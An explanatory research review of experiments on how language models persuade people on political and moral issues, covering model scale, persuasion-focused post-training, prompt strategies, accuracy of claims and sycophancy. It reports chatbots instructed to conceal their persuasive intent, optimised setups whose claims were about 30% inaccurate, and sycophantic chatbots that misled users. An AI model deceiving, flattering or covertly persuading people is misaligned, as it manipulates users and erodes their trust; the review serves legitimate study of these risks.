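The researchers also looked for what made larger models more persuasive. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict a model's effect. The only reliable predictor was whether the model wrote legibly, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that often failed at this persuaded nobody, and once the researchers adjusted for it, size no longer made a significant difference. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores on this measure, so the researchers expected larger models to bring little further gain. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The version published in PNAS in 2025, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, explicitly covers one-off exposure to a written message.

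### Repeating the comparison with conversations

In a conversation, a model also has to answer objections and sustain its case over several turns. Three British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, extended the earlier approach to conversations with 19 models on 707 policy issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants but 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once.

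In the first experiment, ten open models received identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion. Differences between these ten must therefore come from their initial training or from chance. The experiment also included GPT-4o and two Qwen models that Alibaba had post-trained.

This time they measured scale by computation, which comes to about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of training text, a token being a word or part of one. Qwen1.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from 3 trillion tokens:

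6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The table shows the ten open models with identical post-training. The Llama models come from Meta.

| Model | Initial training (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect, pp (SE) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | 1.24 (0.64) |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 26 | 1.68 (0.59) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58 | 3.07 (0.62) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.44 (0.50) |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.89 (0.51) |
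| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 5.24 (0.53) |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.35 (0.55) |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.26 (0.58) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6,300 | 7.95 (0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36,450 | 8.70 (0.31) |

Among models with this post-training, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a 1.83 pp increase in persuasive effect (1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models, including the commercial ones, the increase was 1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13). The Llama models allow a more controlled comparison because one developer trained them all on the same amount of text. The largest used 50 times the computation of the smallest, and its effect was 3.5 pp greater.

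The gains may shrink as models get larger. For each tenfold increase in computation, the effect grew by about 3 pp between Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-7B, and by about 1.4 pp between Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 3.1 405B. A curve predicted the results slightly but not clearly better than a straight line, so Hackenburg and colleagues kept the line. If the curve is closer to the truth, the line overstates how much even larger models would gain.

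The trend with size is not clearly steeper in conversation than for single messages. The earlier single-message estimate of 2.9 pp for ten times the parameters has an interval from about 1.5 to 4.3, which includes the conversation estimate of 1.83, and the two studies measured size differently. The larger change is that a small model fell behind in conversation. Qwen1.5-7B roughly matched the best commercial models when each wrote a single message, but in conversation it was 3.0 pp behind GPT-4o and 3.3 pp behind Llama 3.1 405B. Writing coherently and on topic is apparently not enough to match a large model in conversation. The countries and issues also differed between the studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

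*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British experiments, which were much larger, found an advantage of about 3 pp for conversation, a difference that a smaller study can miss.

### Commercial models of different sizes

Among models with their developers' own post-training, ten times more computation was associated with an increase in persuasiveness of only 0.32 pp. The interval runs from −1.18 to 1.85, which is compatible with no trend and, just barely, with the same trend as in the open models. A direct comparison suggests that the trend is weaker in the commercial models than in the open ones, by 1.39 pp (0.11 to 2.72).

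Part of that weakness could come from poor information about size. Companies keep the scale of their commercial models secret, so the researchers used outside estimates, mostly from the research group Epoch AI. For GPT-4.5, they relied on remarks by industry insiders. These estimates are imprecise. The main table puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a table in the supplement gives a figure four times as high. Random errors in a measure of size make the trend look flatter than it is.

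Still, some of the results are hard to explain by size. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the same effect, 8.45 pp, although GPT-4o had used an estimated 15 times more computation. The third experiment compared four commercial models:

| Model | Estimated initial training (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect, pp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38,100 | 8.62 |
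| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 38,100 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 210,000 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 (beta) | 464,000 | 9.05 |

If the trend for open models applied here, Grok-3 should have beaten both versions of GPT-4o by about 2 pp. It was 0.4 pp ahead of the August version and 2.7 pp behind the March version. The March version also beat GPT-4.5 by a statistically significant 1.3 pp.

The two versions of GPT-4o are the most striking pair because they are thought to be equal in scale and to differ only in post-training. The published estimate of the gap between them is 3.50 pp (2.91 to 4.09). This is slightly larger than the gap in the table because it includes conversations with versions that the researchers had trained further for persuasion. The gap between the unmodified versions is 3.15 pp.

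Hackenburg and colleagues compare this gap with the possible gains from scale. Their trend line predicts that a model with ten times the computation of the leading models of May 2025 would gain 1.59 pp, and one with a hundred times would gain 3.19 pp. They conclude that new post-training methods are more likely than larger models to make chatbots more persuasive.

The comparison is somewhat lopsided because it sets the largest gap found between two versions of a model against the average gain from scale. It also extends the trend line well beyond the models tested, and it assumes that OpenAI changed only the post-training between August and March, which outsiders can't check.

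Qwen1.5-72B offers a better-controlled test, because Alibaba has published both the original model and its own post-trained version. The model's effect was 6.26 pp with the researchers' uniform post-training and 8.68 pp with Alibaba's. The difference of 2.4 pp has a standard error of at most 0.8 pp. On the trend for open models, a gain of that size would take about twenty times as much computation. This is only one model, but it supports the view that post-training can matter as much as a large change in scale. Neither pair shows which part of the post-training made the difference.

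### Training models specifically to persuade

The researchers also tested two kinds of post-training designed to make a model more persuasive, imitation and selection. For imitation, they trained the model further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Selection uses a second model, trained on past conversations to predict changes of opinion, to score several candidate replies at each turn. The chatbot sends the highest-scoring reply, and its own model stays unchanged.

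The second experiment tested both methods, separately and together, on two open models. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points, with standard errors of about 0.4.

| Model | Neither | Imitation | Selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

Selection added 2.32 pp on average (1.89 to 2.75). Imitation added a statistically insignificant 0.26 pp (−0.17 to 0.69). A possible reason is that many conversations looked persuasive because the participant was easy to persuade, and a model learns little from copying the chatbot's side of such a conversation. The scoring model learned from ordinary conversations as well as successful ones, so it was more likely to learn what distinguished them.

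According to the paper's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". That matches the increase for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.93 to 8.97 pp. It is a proportional gain for a fairly weak persuader, so it doesn't show how much post-training would improve the best commercial models.

For commercial models, selection added only 0.63 pp on average (0.21 to 1.05). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that extensive post-training makes a model's replies more consistent. The best candidate would then be hardly better than the average one, so choosing it would gain little. The gains for individual models are imprecise, but they don't seem to fit the alternative explanation that these models were already close to a limit on how far people can be moved. In the third experiment, the two most persuasive models, GPT-4o (March 2025) and GPT-4.5, gained about 1.0 and 1.3 pp, while GPT-3.5 gained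 nothing in the second experiment despite a much smaller effect to begin with.

With selection, Llama 3.1 8B was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an effect of 8.55 pp by the same calculation. The researchers infer that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive chatbots and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. The experiment supports this only in part. The model that scored every reply was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model can reach this level without a large one to score its replies.

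### Information density as the link

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that information density, the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot makes in a conversation, is the common factor in how scale, post-training and instructions affect persuasiveness. They used GPT-4o to extract these claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. Its counts for a sample of 198 messages correlated at 0.87 with the average count of two professional fact-checkers.

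Each conversation used one of eight persuasion prompts, chosen at random. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and the information prompt produced the most claims and was the most persuasive. On average, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 pp increase in persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

The researchers then tested how well information density explained the variation between all their experimental conditions, each a combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation. They predicted the number of claims in each condition and measured how much this number improved predictions of people's final opinions. They compared this improvement with the one from predicting the opinion change in each condition directly. By this measure, information density accounts for 44% of the variation between conditions, and 75% when only commercially post-trained models are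 included. These percentages are shares of the explainable differences between conditions, not of the differences between individuals in whether they change their minds.

The third experiment shows where the explanation works and where it fails. The figures below exclude the information prompt and average the other seven.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect, pp |
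|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 |
| Grok-3 (beta) | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 |

The March version of GPT-4o made 6.5 more claims per conversation than the August version. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would account for 1.9 pp of the 3.3 pp difference in persuasiveness between them. The same rate does not fit Grok-3, which made ten more claims than the August version of GPT-4o and so should have been 3 pp more persuasive, but the difference was only 0.5 pp.

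The number of claims doesn't explain much of the gain from selection either. In the open models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, worth about 0.35 pp at the same rate, but raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of claims rose along with persuasion, but it can account for only about 15% of the increase. The scoring model must mostly have favoured replies that were better in other ways.

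It is also uncertain how much of the persuasion the claims themselves cause. The researchers randomised the prompts, but a prompt that asks for facts also changes a chatbot's tone, the length of its replies and the kind of argument it makes. They found much the same pattern when they repeated the analysis using participants' agreement that they had "learned a lot" from the conversation instead of the number of claims. This guards against errors in counting claims, but people may feel they have learned something because they have been persuaded. A stronger test would vary only the number of claims.

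### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted the 81% of claims that scored above 50 as accurate. On the sample of 198 messages, the ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. However, all these messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the correlation is weaker evidence about how reliable the ratings are for other models' claims.

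Among the open models with the same post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. The share of accurate claims rose from 40% for Qwen1.5-0.5B to 74% for Llama 3.1 405B.

Post-training and prompts often seem to involve a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points, from 88.8% to 76.2%, while the persuasive effect rose. In the open models, selection lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while imitation, which had no clear effect on persuasion, raised accuracy by 4.9 points. The information prompt lowered accuracy for all four commercial models in the third experiment, from 78% to 62% for the March version of GPT-4o and from 73% to 45% for Grok-3.

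These percentages are safer to compare within an experiment than between experiments. GPT-4.5 scored 69.7% in the second experiment and 81.0% in the third, although both experiments used the same issues. Within the second experiment, it was 13 percentage points less accurate than the much older GPT-3.5 and about as accurate as Llama 3.1 8B.

The newer March version of GPT-4o made more accurate claims per conversation than the August version, as well as more inaccurate ones, even though a smaller share of its claims were accurate. Multiplying the figures in the table above gives rough estimates of about seven accurate and two inaccurate claims per conversation for the March version, compared with fewer than three accurate and 0.3 inaccurate for the August version.

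The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used one part of the data to predict which conditions would do best and measured the result in another part, so that lucky results would not inflate the estimate. The persuasive effect was 15.9 pp, and 26.1 pp among people who initially disagreed. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation in these conditions, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition. (The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gives 26.5 pp, 22.1 claims and 29.7%.)

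False claims could be a cause of this greater persuasiveness, since a chatbot that isn't limited to the truth can offer more striking evidence. They could also be a by-product, if a chatbot that produces many claims runs out of claims it can make accurately. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation.

First, Llama 3.1 405B was told in some conversations to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (estimated difference −0.73 percentage points, −1.74 to 0.28). But this was a mild test, because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

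Second, they looked at whether conditions with more false claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. They found no sign of this in any of four sets of conversations, and in two, conditions with more false claims were significantly less persuasive. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 pp, and each additional false claim with almost none. However, they did not randomise accuracy in this analysis, and the third experiment had only four models, so Grok-3, which made many false claims and was only modestly persuasive, may have strongly influenced the result.

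The made-up information test gives a rough upper limit on how much inaccuracy could add to persuasion. In that test, a 2.5-point fall in accuracy could plausibly have added at most 0.28 pp to the persuasive effect. If the effect grows in proportion, the 12.5-point fall in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o could explain at most about 1.4 pp of the 3.5 pp difference in their persuasive effects.

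## Testing the same instruction on several models

Anyone who runs a chatbot can rewrite its instructions in a few minutes, whereas post-training takes data, money and access to the model's files. But an instruction that works well on some models can make others less persuasive, so researchers can't test it on one model and rely on the result for the rest. The information prompt did better than any other in the British experiments. When Chen and colleagues gave the same prompt to other models in the United States, it made OpenAI's models less persuasive.

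### Eight strategies in the British experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues began all eight prompts with the same text, which told the model to persuade the user, to strengthen any agreement the user already felt, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The plain prompt added only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each of the others added a paragraph describing a strategy. The table gives the average difference from the plain prompt across all the experiments, with a standard error of about 0.23 pp.

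| Prompt | What the chatbot had to do | Difference from plain prompt, pp |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts, studies and expert opinions that the user probably doesn't know | +2.29 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other six strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut the user's objections | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people hold this view | +0.04 |
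| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about people's experiences | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the user's moral values and argue that the policy serves them | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views and listen before offering any arguments | −1.53 |

In absolute terms, the information prompt had an effect of 10.60 pp and the plain prompt 8.34 pp.

Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning, where volunteers have used it with some success. A chatbot that spends its first replies listening has less time to argue, which may be part of the problem in a seven-turn conversation. In the third experiment, chatbots with this prompt made 2.4 factual claims per conversation, compared with 21.8 for the information prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may find an AI less empathic than a human listener. They stress that their results show how well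 these models carried out the strategies, not how well the strategies work in general.

The models seem to have followed their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations for every strategy, and the strategy in the prompt got the highest average score each time. No human checked these grades.

The results varied somewhat between rounds. The information prompt beat the plain prompt by 1.4 to 2.8 pp in all four rounds of conversations, but the debate prompt did slightly better than both in the first round. Deep canvassing trailed the plain prompt by 0.7 pp in two rounds and by 3.5 pp in the last.

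The information prompt also helped some models more than others. In the third experiment, it raised the persuasive effect of GPT-4.5 by 5.0 pp, GPT-4o (March 2025) by 3.5, Grok-3 (beta) by 2.8 and GPT-4o (August 2024) by 1.8. These gains are relative to the average of the other seven prompts. That average was about 0.6 pp below the plain prompt, so the gains over the plain prompt were probably a little smaller. GPT-4.5 gained 3.15 pp more than the August version of GPT-4o, with a standard error of 0.91. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the prompt depends on the model.

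### The same prompt in the American experiments

Chen and colleagues copied the information prompt almost word for word and compared it with a plain prompt of their own. The table shows the results for both their studies. The last column gives the change on the original five-point scale, multiplied by 25 to match the British scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Plain, yes/no (pp) | Information, yes/no (pp) | Change, yes/no (pp) | Change, 0 to 100 scale |
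|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Study 1* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 | −2.4 |
| *Study 2* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 | +1.5 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 | −5.9 |

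Suppose a reader wants a single answer from Study 2 and averages the four yes/no changes:

(−9.4 + 2.9 + 3.3 − 2.3) / 4 ≈ −1.4 pp

With the information prompt, GPT-5 lost almost half its persuasive effect, while Claude and Grok became more persuasive. It would therefore be misleading to conclude for any of these models that the prompt makes little difference and slightly reduces persuasiveness.

The prompt also changes which model looks most persuasive. In Study 2, GPT-5 came first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second with the plain prompt, but Claude came first and GPT-5 last with the information prompt. The overall ranking averages over both prompts, but someone trying to persuade voters would presumably try several and keep the best. With each model's better prompt, GPT-5 (20.4) and Claude (20.3) are nearly tied.

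### How firm the pattern is

In Study 1, each yes/no figure has a standard error of 1.1 or 1.2 pp. Without the shared control group's contribution, the change for one model has a standard error of about 1.5 pp. The gains for Claude Sonnet 4 (0.7 pp) and Grok 4 (0.8 pp) are about half that and could easily be chance. GPT-4.1's drop of 4.4 pp is about three times its standard error.

A direct test of whether the models respond differently compares GPT-4.1's change with the average change of the other three:

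−4.4 − 1.1 = −5.5 pp, with a standard error of about 1.7

The difference is clear, but singling out GPT-4.1 after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates it. Study 2 is a fairer test because by then OpenAI's model was the obvious one to focus on.

The published standard errors for Study 2 again include variation between issues and sides, so it is better to compare the prompts within each of the four combinations of issue and side. GPT-5 was less persuasive with the information prompt in all four, by 2.6, 6.8, 8.2 and 22.0 pp, a weighted average of about 8 pp. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more persuasive with it on both sides of the minimum wage and slightly less persuasive on both sides of immigration. Grok 4 was more persuasive with it in three of the four combinations.

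The standard errors within these combinations look too small. For example, when the chatbot argued against a higher minimum wage, Grok 4's effect had a standard error of 1.3 pp for each prompt but 1.6 pp for the two prompts together, even though the combined estimate used twice as many participants. A cautious reader can use an upper limit instead. About 620 people talked to GPT-5 with each prompt, and on a yes/no outcome the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of at most 2.8 pp. With that limit, GPT-5's drop is still almost three standard errors, but the gains for Claude and Grok, a little over 3 pp each when weighted in the same way, are only slightly more than one.

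The information prompt does better on the five-point scale than on the yes/no outcome. The average change across models is +0.9 points out of 100 in both studies on the five-point scale, but −0.3 percentage points in Study 1 and −1.4 in Study 2 on the yes/no outcome. Gemini 3 shows a loss on the yes/no outcome and a gain on the five-point scale. In Study 1, the five-point gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are about two and three standard errors respectively, so they are probably real. The information prompt seems to have changed how strongly people agreed or disagreed more than it changed whether they agreed.

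The fall for GPT is better supported than the rise for the other models because it appears in both studies and under both ways of coding the answers. The rise depends on the model, the issue and the coding.

### What the chatbots did differently

Chen and colleagues analysed the 4,790 conversations from Study 2 to find out why prompts and models differed in persuasiveness. They gave GPT-5 mini small batches of conversations from two groups, such as GPT-5 with each prompt, told it how persuasive each group had been, and asked what might explain the difference. They repeated this and merged similar answers into a list of ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated every conversation from 1 (absent) to 5 (central) on each strategy.

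The second column of the table shows how much further opinions moved towards the chatbot's side, on the five-point scale, for each extra point of rating. The last two columns give GPT-5's average ratings.

| Strategy | Opinion change per rating point | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action outside the chat | +0.379 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Rapport and affirmation | +0.121 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
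| Framing the talk as joint problem-solving | +0.113 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Questions about the user's situation | +0.085 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Replies fitted to what the user said | +0.082 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Appeals to moral values | +0.043 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Specific alternatives or compromises | +0.026 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Named sources, evidence and numbers | +0.007 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Hedging and trade-offs | −0.117 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
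| Argumentative framing | −0.334 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

A human assistant checked the ratings of 100 conversations. Agreement between the assistant and GPT-5.2, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for calls to action, 0.90 for evidence and 0.72 for argumentative framing, but only 0.22 for hedging.

The second column doesn't show which techniques work, because nobody randomly assigned these strategies and what a chatbot writes depends partly on the user's replies. In one of the published examples, the chatbot writes "Great, glad we're on the same page!" before urging the participant to contact their representatives. A user who is already changing their mind gets a call to action, so calls to action would correlate with large opinion changes even if they persuaded nobody. Similarly, a chatbot has more to rebut when the user keeps objecting, which would make argumentative framing look counterproductive.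 Chen and colleagues give the same warning.

Repeating the analysis only among conversations with the same model and prompt hardly changed the figures (the one for calls to action rose to 0.410). This rules out the explanation that, say, GPT-5 with the plain prompt was persuasive for other reasons and also used many calls to action. It doesn't rule out explanations based on how individual users reacted.

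Chen and colleagues suggest calls to action as a possible reason for GPT-5's success with the plain prompt, but the evidence is mixed. The information prompt lowered GPT-5's rating for calls to action by 0.61. At 0.379 per rating point, this predicts a fall of 0.23 in its persuasive effect on the five-point scale, close to the actual fall of 0.24. However, GPT-5 also became less argumentative, which by the same reasoning should have raised its effect by 0.17. Calls to action also became rarer for Claude and Grok, yet their effects rose.

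Asking fewer questions was a change more specific to GPT-5. With the information prompt, its rating for questions about the user fell by 1.2 points, compared with about 0.3 for Claude and Grok, and its rating for rapport also fell the most. Perhaps GPT-5 followed the instruction to lead with evidence so literally that it stopped holding a conversation. The ratings can only suggest this explanation. Testing it would require randomly telling GPT-5 to present evidence with or without questions.

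The result for evidence is also hard to interpret. The information prompt raised the average rating for evidence from between 1.5 and 2.3 to between 4.0 and 4.8, depending on the model, yet conversations with more evidence moved opinion no further (interval −0.013 to 0.026). This appears to contradict the British finding that prompts producing more factual claims persuaded more, but chatbots may cite more sources to sceptical users, which would hide a real benefit. The British estimate is less prone to this problem because it compares randomly assigned prompts.

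### Why the two sets of results disagree

Chen and colleagues think their results probably differ because they tested different models. They also mention that Lin and colleagues used a different method, forbidding the chatbot to use facts, but that does not apply to the British experiments. Their own data show that the model matters. Within each American study, people were randomly assigned to models and prompts, so the country, the issues and the kind of participant cannot by themselves explain why the information prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive but not Claude.

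Model age is too simple an explanation for the different results. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, only weeks after the March version of GPT-4o, which gained 3.5 percentage points from the information prompt in Britain. The difference isn't common to all OpenAI models either, since GPT-4.5 gained more than any other model in that experiment. If the model is the reason, the prompt's effect must vary between individual versions, and no version was tested in both sets of experiments.

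The plain prompts also differed. Chen and colleagues asked for concise replies in plain text in their plain prompt but not in their information prompt, and only the information prompt told the model to hide its goal. In the British experiments, both prompts had the same opening and neither asked for brevity. The American comparison therefore combines the effect of asking for evidence with the effect of no longer asking for brevity. That could matter most for GPT-5, which wrote far more than the other models. The survey moved people on after 500 seconds, so long replies left less time for discussion, and GPT-5's users typed a median of 50 words, compared with 68 to 82 for users of the other models. This explanation is a guess, because Chen and colleagues do not report these word counts separately for each prompt.

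The outcome scale accounts for part of the disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three non-GPT models gained an average of 2.0 points in Study 1 and 3.1 in Study 2, close to the British average of 2.3, so most of the disagreement disappears for these models. It remains for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which lost points on both scales.

The issues and the country may also affect how well the information prompt works. The prompt asks for facts that the user is unlikely to know, and Americans have probably heard more of the arguments about immigration and the minimum wage than Britons have about some of the 707 issues in the other study. The prompt's advantage was smallest, at 1.4 pp, in the first British round, which used only ten issues. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because that round also included many small open models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained from the prompt on the minimum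 wage, a very familiar issue.

An experiment could separate the two main explanations by testing GPT-5 with the information prompt, the British plain prompt and the American plain prompt, using the same issues and participants. If GPT-5 did about 8 percentage points worse with the information prompt than with either plain prompt, the cause would be the model. If it did worse than with the American prompt but not the British one, the cause would be the American prompt's wording, most likely its request for concise replies.

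## Comparing conversational styles and pace

Many comparisons of conversational style mix manner with content. For example, asking a chatbot for concise replies changes its manner but also limits how much it can argue. In an experiment described in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. It also agreed with people more often, exchanged more pleasantries, used longer words and gave more practical help, such as the names of vegan brands. Any of these differences could account for its persuasiveness.

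### Keeping the arguments the same

To test style on its own, researchers keep the model and the arguments fixed, vary only the style, and randomly assign people to the versions. They can write the arguments in advance and tell the model to use no others. They can also have a model rewrite finished answers without changing the facts, as *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility* (Byeon, Oh and Hsieh, 2026) did with GPT-4. Counting the words and factual claims in each version is still useful, because a model told to sound friendly may fill part of its reply with compliments.

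Conversely, researchers who want to vary how far a chatbot agrees with people can hold its tone and format constant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), all versions of the chatbot had the same instructions on tone and format, and differed only in whether they affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or challenged them.

Researchers also need to check whether users noticed the change in a chatbot's style, a step psychologists call a manipulation check. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for this purpose. People rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher on it than chatbots designed not to be, a very large difference. The questionnaire also shows which parts of the style changed. The two kinds of chatbot differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but only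 0.46 on excitement.

If a new style has no effect and nobody noticed it, the change may have been too weak. But users can be influenced by a style without noticing it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. The more sycophantic one misled them, yet the vast majority could not tell the two apart.

### Warmth

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested warmth with GPT-5.4 and 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city at risk of flooding, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. They approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they asked an assistant questions, and it used the same prewritten arguments against the experts with everyone. Afterwards, participants decided on the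 budget and rated their confidence again.

The neutral assistant replied with a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and a closing sentence. The warm assistant used the same structure but opened by praising the question and added emojis. Half of the participants in each group also got explanations that referred to their own work, studies or hobbies.

Participants did rate the warm assistant as warmer. Among people whose explanations were not tailored to them, warmth made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7.2 points of confidence (SE 3.3, p = 0.031). The estimates imply the opposite for people with tailored explanations:

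−7.2 + 11.3 = +4.1 points

The 11.3-point figure is the interaction between warmth and tailoring. Averaged over both kinds of explanation, the effect of warmth is about −1.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 2.4, so the experiment doesn't show that warmth makes a chatbot less persuasive in general. Even the 7.2-point loss is uncertain. With about 100 people per version, an experiment would miss a true effect that large about four times in ten, and significant estimates from small experiments tend to be too large. The loss was no longer significant after Yazan and colleagues adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, which had changed along with the manner.

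Warmth did not detectably change participants' trust in the assistant or their reliance on it. They trusted the warm assistant about as much as the neutral one, perhaps because they already found the neutral one fairly warm (4.5 on a seven-point scale). The researchers measured reliance by whether people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. Between 54% and 60% did so with each version of the assistant, though a yes/no measure can miss small shifts in confidence. There was no control group, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway.

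A larger experiment, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also found no significant effect of tone on people's judgments. In it, 804 Americans imagined being in a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with them or did not, in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Replies that sided with them raised their rating of how right they were by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale (1.75 to 2.39), but tone did not significantly change that rating or their willingness to make amends.

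### Agreement and flattery

A chatbot that sides with the user chooses different arguments as well as seeming warmer. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one did the opposite. The one-sided choice of facts accounted for the effect on people's views, and validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation.

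In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that ordinary chatbots bring people closer together, although the evidence above suggests that they might drive people apart because they are already somewhat sycophantic. The study gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which of two options they leaned towards. They then made each decision either alone, after chatting with an ordinary AI (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2), or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

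The ordinary AI was biased towards the user, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought the final choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for a prediction, and 82% expected the AI to push the choices apart. With the more sycophantic version, the bias rose to 59 points and the choices ended up further apart than with the ordinary AI, but not significantly further apart than without any AI (p = 0.34).

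The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues also found that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and that only models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree did. An ordinary chatbot that mostly agrees still mentions some facts on the other side, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Most people also know less about an investment problem than about their own view of abortion, so they can learn more from a chatbot about the investment.

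The measured effect of a style also depends on what it is compared with. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those with the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. This gap combines the effect of approval with the effect of disapproval. The researchers did not include a neutral version because people often read "neutral" replies as mild approval.

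None of this evidence shows that flattery helps a chatbot persuade people of a view they don't hold. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for such an effect and found no evidence that flattery and validation made people more willing to accept critical information.

### Expressed personality

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o with eight personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The 360 participants, all previous charity donors in the EU or the UK, each spent three minutes chatting with one version while it asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. They then said how much of an imaginary €10 they would give.

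The researchers used a separate group of 193 people to test whether the chatbot's personalities were recognisable, so that questions about its manner could not influence anyone's donation. They correctly identified optimism or pessimism 89% of the time and rational or emotional reasoning 74% of the time, but authority or submissiveness only 59% of the time. When the chatbot was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognised it as submissive. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether submissiveness affects donations.

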